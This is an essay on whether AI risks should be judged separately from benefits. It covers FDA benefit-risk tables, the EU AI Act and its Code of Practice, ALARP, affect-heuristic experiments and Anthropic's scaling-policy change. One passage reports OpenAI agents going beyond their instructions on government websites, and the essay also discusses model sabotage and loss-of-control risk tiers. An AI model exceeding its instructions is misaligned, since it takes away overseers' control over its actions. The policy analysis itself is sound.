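Drug regulation gives benefits and risks equal attention. Under US law, a new drug must be safe and effective before a company can sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) that, because all drugs can have adverse effects, a company demonstrates a drug's safety by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. By this definition, a study of risks alone could not establish that a drug is safe. For example, a side effect that is acceptable in a cancer treatment might be unacceptable in a hay fever remedy.

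In 2012 Congress told the FDA to organise this judgment with a structured framework, without changing the criteria for approval. The framework is a table. Reviewers set out the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in the other. Two rows describe the situation the drug would enter, and two describe the drug itself. The table below keeps the FDA's headings and lists under them questions a reviewer might ask about a medical chatbot.

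| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | What health problems do users bring, and how good are the data? | How much does late or bad advice matter to these users? |
| Current treatment options | How do people manage with search engines, advice lines and doctors? | What need do the alternatives leave unmet? |
| Benefit | What did trials with real users find, and how precisely? | Are the gains large enough to matter to users? |
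| Risk and risk management | How often does the chatbot miss emergencies, and do warnings help? | Which risks remain serious after precautions? |

Below the rows, a final field contains the overall conclusion. Reviewers must explain in words why the benefits do or don't outweigh the risks, given how serious the condition is and what else patients can take. The approach is qualitative, so they don't score the rows and add them up.

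The rows keep the evidence on benefit separate from the evidence on risk. For benefit, reviewers consider how large the effect is, how long it lasts and whether patients care about it. For risk, they consider how severe and how frequent an adverse event is, whether it is reversible, and how certain it is that the drug caused it. A critic who thinks the agency has underestimated a side effect can dispute that row without disputing the others. This addresses much of the earlier worry that a single net figure would hide a joint study's findings on harm.

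The rows on the condition and on existing treatments are perhaps the most useful for language models, because reviewers have to state a baseline to fill them in. The FDA may accept greater risk, and more uncertainty, for a serious disease that has no good treatment. It is stricter with preventive medicines, which healthy people may take. Reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts on two chatbots with identical test results if only one of them is for people who can't get to a doctor.

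Drug reviewers also consider harm to people other than the patient when necessary. For opioid painkillers, the FDA considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never supposed to take the drug. A joint assessment of a language model's risks and benefits can likewise include people who are harmed by the model but never use it, who would be missed if the assessment compared only what users gain and lose.

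The comparison with drugs is limited. Each drug comes to the FDA with a proposed use and an intended group of patients, and the table depends on both. A general language model can do things as different as drafting contracts and discussing rashes. A reviewer could fill in the table for discussing rashes, but there is no obvious way to fill it in for the model as a whole. Drug companies also have to submit evidence of both benefits and risks before they can sell a drug. If they submitted only studies of harm, reviewers would have nothing to put in the benefit row.

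A joint framework also does not guarantee that regulators will count every forgone benefit. Sunstein's most familiar example, patients who go without a good drug while testing continues, comes from drug regulation itself. A reviewer can fill in every row of the framework correctly and still leave out what patients lost during the years it took to gather the evidence. The agency reduces that loss by accepting more uncertainty about drugs for serious diseases, but it then makes more mistakes about the drugs it approves early.

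### Benefits in the DeepMind list of risks

Risks and benefits are hard to study apart. Even the taxonomy of risks that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021 contains several benefits. One of its 21 entries is "disparate access to benefits", which they class as an observed risk. They describe how this disparity can reinforce itself. Developers find it easier to build applications for groups that a model already serves well, so other groups get fewer good applications, and poorer populations gain less from the technology.

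It is reasonable to worry that a model will benefit some groups more than others, but this concern is hard to handle in a study that leaves out benefits. Suppose a rich group gains 10 from a model and a poor group gains 4. Withdrawing the model would close the gap of 6 but leave both groups worse off. Weidinger and colleagues don't suggest withdrawal, and point instead to choices such as which languages to train a model in. But to explain why the right remedy is better training rather than withdrawal, they have to judge that the poor group's benefit is worth having.

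The entry on creative work in the list of risks has a similar difficulty. Weidinger and colleagues compare a model that imitates artists without breaching copyright to "patent-busting", in which a company makes a drug similar enough to a patented one to replace it but different enough to be legal. The patent holder loses, but more patients get the treatment. They conclude that the distribution of harm and benefit from imitation by language models needs further study, which would mean assessing the two together.

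Weidinger and colleagues warn that methods for reducing toxic speech had made models work less well for marginalised groups, which is the kind of risk trade-off Graham and Wiener describe. They could identify this loss as a second risk because "lower performance by social group" is also on their list. If the same methods had made a model equally less useful to everybody, without making it any less accurate, the loss would not have fitted any of the 21 entries in their taxonomy, although it could be much larger than the unequal one.

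They also advise developers considering an application to ask whether it is likely to be "net beneficial". They point out that some surveillance tools might do harm even when they work accurately. This is good advice, but to follow it developers need to know an application's benefits as well as its risks.

Studying risks apart from benefits works worst when the harm is that a benefit is shared unequally, or when the harm comes with a gain for someone else. Most of these harms are in the sixth area of the taxonomy, which covers jobs, creative work, access and the environment. Some other risks can still be studied separately, since researchers can study a model leaking someone's address without knowing what the model is good for.

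### One document or one study

A defender of separate assessment can accept nearly all of this, because different people can produce the findings that a report puts side by side. One team could estimate how many emergencies a chatbot misses and another how many people it sends to a doctor in time, and an editor could enter the results in different rows of one table. The drug framework deliberately keeps risks and benefits in separate rows, and the National Research Council wanted to protect assessors from the preferences of the people who would use their results. So part of the dispute is about what the final document should contain. On that point the advocates of joint appraisal have the better argument, because anyone deciding whether to release a chatbot should see both sets of results.

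The rest of the dispute is about how closely the two teams must coordinate before they start. One question the FDA suggests for its overall conclusion is whether the patients most likely to suffer a serious adverse event are also the most likely to benefit. Separate totals of benefits and harms can't show this. Suppose that 1,000 users of a medical chatbot already have a diagnosis and 1,000 don't. Among those with a diagnosis, the chatbot helps 100 people and harms 10. Among those without one, it helps 20 and harms 40. If each case of help or harm counts equally, releasing the chatbot to everyone gives a net benefit of 70, with 120 people helped and 50 harmed, while releasing it only to people with a diagnosis gives a net benefit of 90.

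If a risk team sorted its results by age and a benefit team sorted its results by income, both would get their totals right and neither would find the better option. The teams can work separately and disagree about how promising the technology is, but to find that option they need to agree in advance on the model, the baseline and the groups of users they will compare. This is easier if someone has already listed the options the developer is choosing between.

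## The case for limits that benefits cannot override

Even when people agree on the model, the baseline and the groups of users to compare, many would refuse to act on some of the results. Suppose that a language model would save 10,000 patients a year, but would also give a terrorist group the help it needed to kill 1,000 people. Releasing it would save a net 9,000 lives. Someone who believes in fixed limits would still hold the model back until its developer had removed the danger, even if it would save 100,000 patients.

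A limit that benefits cannot override is a *risk acceptance criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for how much remaining risk is tolerable. If society should judge some risks this way, that is a better reason to study them on their own than any Weidinger and colleagues gave in 2021. To find out whether a model exceeds a fixed limit, a developer needs only an estimate of the risk, because the benefits cannot change the answer.

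### Risks to people who neither consent nor gain

The philosophical case begins with an objection to adding up different people's gains and losses. Cost-benefit analysis does this much as someone deciding on an operation weighs the pain against years of better health. But the patient who suffers the pain also enjoys the health. When a company's customers gain and a stranger loses, the stranger bears the loss without sharing the gain. John Rawls made this objection in 1971 to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. He argued that it fails to take the distinction between persons seriously.

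T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, gave a well-known example in 1998. Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, their combined disappointment will outweigh Jones's pain in any sum that counts both. Scanlon thinks the station should stop the broadcast however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

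Jones is certain to suffer, but most technologies expose many people to a small chance of harm. An absolute right against such exposure would forbid driving, since any driver may hit a pedestrian. Asking for everyone's consent would not help much, because a single refusal could stop a hospital or a railway. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians can reasonably accept some danger from traffic because the same roads bring them ambulances and groceries.

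The medical chatbot that passed a cost-benefit test earlier does quite well by this standard. It gains ten million users $5 each but costs a hundred of them $200,000 each. Spread over all the users, the losses come to $2 each. If they all face the same risk and know about it, each has an expected net gain of $3, so using the chatbot is to everyone's advantage beforehand, even though it will badly hurt a hundred of them. Suppose instead that the hundred are pensioners who never use the model and lose their savings to scams written with its help. The totals are the same, but the pensioners get no share of the gain, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk.

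Under Hansson's rule, an assessor may not use one person's benefit to justify another person's risk, and so still has to know who receives the benefits. Economists can partly meet the objection with distributional weights, which make a loss count for more when certain people bear it, but a large enough gain to others will still outweigh it. An absolute limit goes further than Hansson's rule, since it could protect people even from a risk that was to their own advantage. It therefore needs a further reason, such as that the harm would be irreversible or that nobody can estimate the benefits reliably.

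### Bans and benefits in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains both fixed limits and some weighing of benefits against harms. It defines risk as risk analysts do, by the probability and severity of harm, so a system's benefits don't affect how risky it is. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, using biometric data to infer people's religion or politics, and scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. A company can't escape these bans by showing that its customers find the product useful. Some bans do have exceptions, for benefits that lawmakers decided in advance were important enough. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places, under strict conditions, to search for a missing person or prevent a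 terrorist attack.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, added two more bans. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate images depends on consent, as the rights-based argument would suggest, regardless of how much other people want the images. But developers don't have to guarantee zero risk. If a system is not intended to produce such material, selling it is illegal only when the material is a reasonably foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

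In the preamble to the same law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers base the bans on rights such as human dignity and private life. They also describe the bans as proportionate interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and they leave room for doctors to use such images when a patient cannot consent. So they had considered the bans' drawbacks before making them binding.

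The Act allows benefits to count much more openly in its list of high-risk uses, such as hiring staff or detecting cheating in exams. These uses are legal but must meet special requirements. Under Article 7, the European Commission may add a use to the list if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. One criterion the Commission must consider is the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society. This fits poorly with the Act's definition of risk, because the usefulness of a hiring tool changes neither the probability nor the severity of the harm it does. The Commission could leave a harmful use off the list because it also had large benefits. The same criteria apply to removing a use, but then the Commission must also make sure that the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

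Other criteria in the article are close to Hansson's concerns, including whether people can realistically opt out and whether they are in a weaker position than whoever uses the system on them. But the Commission only has to take these into account along with the benefits, and none has priority. The 2026 amendments changed neither Article 7 nor the definition of risk, but they delayed the rules for listed uses until December 2, 2027.

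### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

The most advanced general-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of these models can follow to comply with that part. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. The experts who led its drafting expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Developers who sign must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

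In Commitment 4, the signatories promise to set acceptance criteria and to decide by them. For each of the four risks, they define tiers, which are measurable levels of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. They explain how they will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they add a safety margin in case their tests underestimate the model or people get around its safeguards. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's test scores have tended to be 10 points too low. The developer should then treat a score of 50% as the limit.

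Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment before they proceed.

Neither of the two measures under Commitment 4 mentions benefits. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report that includes their reasons for proceeding with a model, but they only have to explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation invalid, and how they reached the decision. They don't have to describe the model's benefits. The preamble comes closest to discussing benefits when it encourages precautions that reduce a specific danger while "maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as protecting against biological threats without making a model less useful in medicine. This is a reason to prefer one safeguard to another,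 but it doesn't permit anyone to accept a risk above the limit.

The code keeps benefits out of the decision about a particular model, but developers write the limits themselves. Although they have to justify those limits, nothing in Commitment 4 stops a company from choosing a generous one because it expects large benefits. Anthropic has since moved from absolute limits to a risk-benefit determination in its own policy.

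The same guidelines can also set limits and call for weighing benefits. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to check them before each major investment in a model. They quote the US standards agency NIST, which recommends that when a system presents catastrophic risks, work on it "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage them. They also advise developers to examine a model's expected benefits and costs. A developer following this guidance could apply the limit first and weigh benefits and costs only for models that pass.

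### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulators have for decades combined a limit on risk with weighing costs against safety, under the principle that a risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, described three zones in guidance from 2001. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below a much lower line, the regulator usually asks for nothing more. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next precaution would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it adds. For members of the public, the regulator suggested an upper limit of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, and a lower line of 1 in a million.

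Suppose that 100,000 people with heart disease use a medical chatbot, and its bad advice kills 30 of them a year. That is 3 in 10,000, three times the upper limit, so the developer may not offer them the chatbot, however much it helps everyone else. The developer then has the chatbot refer anyone who mentions chest pain to an emergency number, and deaths fall to 5 a year. The risk is now 0.5 in 10,000, which is inside the band, so costs begin to matter. Say the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, and regards a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the value of the safety gained. The developer must then accept costs of up to £6 million for each death prevented. Having nurses check doubtful answers would cost £5 million a year and prevent one death, so ALARP requires it, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Putting doctors on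 call day and night would cost another £20 million and prevent one more death, which is over the £6 million threshold, so the developer may leave that out. The remaining 4 deaths a year are tolerable under the rule.

The calculation doesn't include the chatbot's value to its users, which would matter only if a precaution reduced it. The weighing inside the band is therefore much narrower than a full comparison of risks and benefits.

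Analysts can easily leave out the upper limit when they turn the principle into a formula. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applied the principle to machine learning, using X-ray images of welds as an example. It compared a human inspector, who costs £350 per image and is assumed never to make a mistake, with a model working alone and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the welds where the model reports a serious fault. In tests, the model passed as sound 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with gas pores. The best option depended on how common faults were. For instance, if cracks were the only fault, the hybrid would be better than the human inspector if more than 87.2% of the welds were sound.

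Di Francesco and colleagues define a model's risk as its expected cost, count good outcomes as negative costs, and choose the model with the lowest total. This is a sensible way to choose between inspection methods, but it would never rule out a model for being too dangerous if its benefits were large enough. Without an upper limit on risk, ALARP becomes much like an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

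### Where the limit comes from

Someone has to choose the limit, and it is hard to see how they could do so without considering benefits. For workers, the Health and Safety Executive suggested an upper limit of 1 death a year per 1,000, which was roughly the risk in the most dangerous occupations. Society tolerated those occupations because it wanted fish and coal, and workers tolerated them because they wanted the wages. The regulator even accepted that there might be exceptional reasons to continue an activity above the limit.

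A defender of limits can reply that a rule may be based on weighing benefits against risks without repeating that weighing in every case. Officials consider journey times as well as accidents when they set a speed limit, but a driver who breaks it can't avoid the penalty by proving that the trip was important. There are good reasons to treat AI developers the same way. They profit from their models, so they are likely to overestimate the benefits, and the people exposed to a risk can rely more on a fixed limit than on a new calculation each time. This is a convincing defence of the division of labour in the Code of Practice, but it also means that somebody must study the benefits whenever the limit is reviewed, even if the people applying it can ignore them.

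Rights can justify some limits without weighing benefits. The ban on intimate images doesn't depend on what the images are worth, because the person in the picture can say yes or no. But for a small risk spread over millions of people, rights give no basis for choosing between a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. A limit of zero would be less arbitrary, but it would rule out almost everything, including the car airbags that saved far more people than they killed.

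Limits on individual risk also don't account for the number of people exposed. At a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a product with 100,000 users could cause 10 deaths a year and one with 300 million users could cause 30,000. British regulators had a separate criterion for disasters. They considered an accident that could kill 50 or more people intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A criterion like this suits systemic risks better. But there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, which is presumably why the Code of Practice has developers define most of their tiers by what a model can do.

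The most serious difficulty with fixed limits is that enforcing them can cause deaths by withholding benefits. If the chatbot that killed 30 heart patients a year also saved 50 others, withholding it would lead to 20 more deaths a year. A believer in rights can answer that the company is responsible for the deaths its advice causes, but not for deaths from heart disease. That is a good reason to protect a stranger who bears the risk and gains nothing, but a poor reason to keep the chatbot from the patients, who would be safer with it and might well choose it. Fixed limits are therefore much easier to defend for risks to third parties than for risks to a product's users.

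### When rivals continue

A developer that respects a limit may find that others don't. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It was the company's second pause in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). President Trump said that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes". A few days later OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

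Whether one developer's restraint protects anyone depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disastrous accident in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, it falls to about 8.6%, removing nearly all of the risk that developer posed. Misuse is different, because a criminal who can't get help from one company's model may get it from another's. The model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what other models and existing tools already pose, may then be close to zero.

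By similar reasoning, the European Commission's code exempts signatories from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable for any single model, since thieves would gain little. But if developers applied the same reasoning to every limit, each could point to what the others had already released, and the total risk could keep rising even though no single developer had added much.

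An agreement between developers could prevent this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. On this view, no benefit could make up for losing control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman cite benefits, such as new treatments for diseases, as reasons to keep building AI, but a developer could not use them to justify passing a threshold.

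They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower scores, so the limit would be a score that models may not go below. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure earlier that month and published the company's own figures, though he acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

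A limit on perplexity may leave a lot of room for progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its figures too and supporting shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks like writing code by trial and reward. Developers would probably put more effort into that stage if the first were capped. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much models improve without a change in perplexity, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.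 If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a cap would slow progress by about half rather than stop it.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is unfair to the principle, because a limit that loosens only when safeguards improve can still stop a developer whose safeguards are inadequate. But it is a reasonable criticism of the proposal as it stood in November, since without an agreed number and an outside inspector, each company would decide for itself whether it had done enough.

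## Whether thinking about benefits distorts the judgment of risk

A company that decides for itself whether a model is safe enough also knows what it will gain by deciding that it is. Supporters of assessing risks first and alone can argue that people underrate a danger when they have the rewards in mind. If they are right, this would be a better reason for separate studies than any in the DeepMind report. It would also count against joint appraisals such as the FDA's table, in which the same reviewers can fill in both the benefit and risk rows. Psychologists can test whether thinking about rewards has this effect.

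### Experiments on linked judgments

In the best-known early study, *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994), Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic asked people how risky and how beneficial they considered a range of activities and technologies. The more beneficial people thought something was, the less risky they tended to think it. The pattern held on both measures used in the study and was associated with people's overall opinion of the technology.

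A technology's actual risks and benefits don't have to be opposites. Chemotherapy is both dangerous and valuable, and a lucky charm is neither. If anything, the dangerous products still on sale should be more useful than average, because people will have given up most of the ones that were dangerous and useless. When people instead rate riskier technologies as less beneficial, they may be basing both ratings on a single feeling about the technology. But the correlation alone doesn't show that one judgment influences the other, because people can also have good grounds for thinking that something is both useful and safe, as most vaccines are.

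To find out whether thinking about benefits distorts the judgment of risk, researchers have to change one judgment and see what happens to the other. Melissa Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues did this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In their first experiment, students rated a list of hazards, some of them under time pressure. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger among the students under time pressure, as you would expect if people rely on a quick feeling when they have no time to think.

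In the second experiment, about 200 students read a short message saying that either the benefits or the risks of a technology (nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives) were high or low. Their judgments of the side that the message didn't mention tended to shift too. People who read that the benefits were high tended to see less risk, and people who read that the risks were high tended to see less benefit. Finucane and colleagues called this reliance on a general good or bad feeling the *affect heuristic*.

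In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment. They estimated the original correlation at −0.74, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.92 to −0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In two larger studies of the same three technologies, they again found a strong negative relationship, but one of the four messages did not have the predicted effect. People who read that the benefits were low did not see more risk. Judgments of risk also seemed easier to change than judgments of benefit, and the relationship could depend on people's mood.

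There is decent evidence that a message about a technology's great benefits, much like a product launch, can make the technology seem safer even if it contains no information about safety. Supporters of separate assessment should worry about this effect.

### Surveys about AI

Surveys find a similar pattern for AI, though they can't show what causes it. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 scenarios, in fields ranging from medical care to warfare. Perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.5% of the variation in how much people valued a scenario overall. Benefit had a weight of 0.672 and risk a weight of −0.490. From these figures one can work out roughly how closely risk and benefit were related to each other. If *r* is the correlation between them,

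0.965 ≈ 0.672² + 0.490² − 2 × 0.672 × 0.490 × *r*

which gives an *r* of about −0.4. Scenarios that people considered risky were ones they also tended to consider less beneficial. Some of this is surely sensible, since an AI weapon and an AI tumour detector really do differ in both respects. A survey that compares scenarios with each other can't separate that kind of good sense from the affect heuristic.

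The same research group also compared the German public with 119 academic experts on AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit in the scenarios. In judging the scenarios overall, the public weighed risk about half as heavily as benefit, and the experts weighed it about a third as heavily. The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States in 2025. Of the AI experts it surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

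The experts may know more. But people who like a technology are also more likely to make a career of it, and the affect heuristic would then lead them to see large benefits and small risks. This could bias risk assessments, because most people qualified to assess an advanced model belong to the group that likes AI best.

### What the experiments leave open

Professional risk assessors might be better at keeping judgments of risk and benefit apart than the students who rated nuclear power and food preservatives, but there is some evidence that they aren't immune. *The Affect Heuristic* (Slovic and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which British toxicologists first rated 30 chemicals as good or bad, quickly and intuitively. They then judged the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The risk at that exposure should be tiny for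 nearly all the chemicals, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the ones they liked less, with a median correlation of −0.50. However, they made these ratings without data in front of them, and feelings have less room to influence the result when a toxicologist spends a year on tumour counts.

The experiments also don't show that the shift was a mistake. Nobody had a correct answer to compare the ratings with, so some readers' judgments of nuclear power may have moved closer to the truth.

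The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies compared assessors who examined a product's benefits with assessors who didn't, so they don't show whether leaving benefits out of a risk assessment reduces the distortion. Someone who works for the developer of a medical chatbot knows what it is for even if the assessment doesn't cover benefits. The experiment with time pressure suggests that slower, more analytical work would weaken the link between judgments of risk and benefit, but a study of both can also be slow and analytical.

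A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show 100 doctors the same 200 answers from a chatbot and ask how likely each answer was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would first read about a trial in which the chatbot shortened consultations. If that half rated the answers less dangerous, developers would have a good reason to withhold information about benefits from their risk assessors until the ratings were final. If both halves gave the same ratings, this argument for separation would be much weaker.

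Separation can also cause the opposite error. Reading a long list of harms, like reading the message that the risks were high, may lead people to underrate the benefits. Suppose a chatbot would prevent 110 serious illnesses a year and cause 100. If an official reads the study of harms first and marks the benefits down by 15% as a result, he will count only 93.5 illnesses prevented and withhold the chatbot. An official who reads the study of benefits first might make the opposite mistake and approve a product that does more harm than good. Separate studies would protect the people who assess the risks, but somebody must eventually read both studies, and the first could bias how they judge the second. If judgments of risk are easier to move than judgments of benefit, as Efendić and colleagues found, protecting the risk assessors still matters more.

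Any such distortion matters more for verbal ratings than for counts. Feelings can hardly change a count of how many emergencies a chatbot missed in a test, but they can easily influence whether someone describes the remaining danger as "low" or "very low". AI developers use words like these for their most serious risks.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes its judgments of risk and benefit in one document. It used to rely on a limit instead. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have specified safeguards in place. It said it had weighed the risks and benefits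 of developing advanced models when it set these standards, so staff who applied them to a particular model did not have to repeat that weighing.

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026. In early December, the latest version listed on its policy page was 3.4, from July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of catastrophe, the company has to assess the risk that remains after its precautions. It then assesses the overall risk. After that, it makes a *risk-benefit determination*, explaining whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, why.

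The report's headings follow the order that a supporter of assessing risks first would choose, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to settle the risk ratings before turning to the benefits. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the whole report. Requiring them to settle the ratings first would take almost no effort and would address much of the concern that the experiments raise.

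The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. But if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models' marginal risk is small, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

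The company faces further requirements if it finds that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by the argument from marginal risk. It must then compare itself with its competitors, explain what it has done to warn the public, and analyse the benefits, "if any", of keeping its models or building better ones. The explicit call for a benefits analysis therefore comes when the risks are already high and the company wants to continue anyway. Someone worried about biased judgment would ask for the analysis much sooner, because an estimate made when little depended on it would give everyone something to check later estimates against.

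Anthropic mainly defends the new policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build better safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers determine the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests had often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the policy still commits it to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

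The argument that the world benefits when Anthropic stays among the leading AI companies may be correct, but it makes risks and benefits harder to judge impartially. By this argument, a new model that keeps the company among the leaders helps the world as well as the company's sales, so employees who apply it will seldom find that the public interest conflicts with their employer's.

The old policy could also distort the judgment of risk, even though its fixed thresholds kept benefits to society out of the decision. Declaring that a model had passed a higher threshold would have obliged Anthropic to pay for very costly safeguards, or even to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Under version 3, the company can admit to a serious risk and carry on if it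 can explain why. That makes it easier to be honest, which is probably the best argument for putting the judgments of risk and benefit in one document.

Admitting a risk may also achieve less than before. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have that effect. They were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they would rather have a company be open about its constraints than keep promises it won't follow in practice. They also note that the old commitment let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But they say that, by its own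 logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open.

### The February determination

The first determination appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of help with known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of help with new types of such weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The discussion of benefits takes up about four of the report's roughly 100 pages.

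The report covers three kinds of benefit. The first is extra effort on especially useful applications, such as tools for biologists and discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits. The second is developing safety practices and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt. The third is informing governments and the public about what AI can do and how it might go wrong. The report's few figures measure activity. For example, more than 10,000 scientists had used some of the company's research tools in the previous 28 days, but the report doesn't estimate what they gained.

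Two of these three benefits are largely ways of reducing the risks of AI. The section includes almost no benefits like the help a medical chatbot might give millions of people, because the company counts only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole. That baseline is reasonable, since most users of Claude could switch to a competitor if it disappeared, but it makes the "benefits" in the determination quite different from what most readers will have in mind. The company is asking whether the world is safer and somewhat better off with Anthropic among the leading developers, which is a much narrower question than whether advanced AI is worth its risks.

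Just before it discusses benefits, the report describes a risk that is hard to estimate. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help others build them sooner. Competitors can train on its models' output or learn from leaks, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but the company says it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The report concludes that acceleration could raise or lower the overall risk, and treats this as a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

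The caveat about acceleration could decide the result. Suppose that Anthropic adds 5 units of benefit, that the direct risks of its models subtract 1, and that acceleration could add or subtract up to 20. The total then lies between −16 and +24, and better evidence about the first two figures would barely narrow that range. The company nevertheless finds that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work keeps Anthropic in a position to do a number of "potentially beneficial" things. Without an estimate for acceleration, the report doesn't contain a full cost-benefit calculation, so this finding is an opinion about the company's strategy, though it may be a well-informed one.

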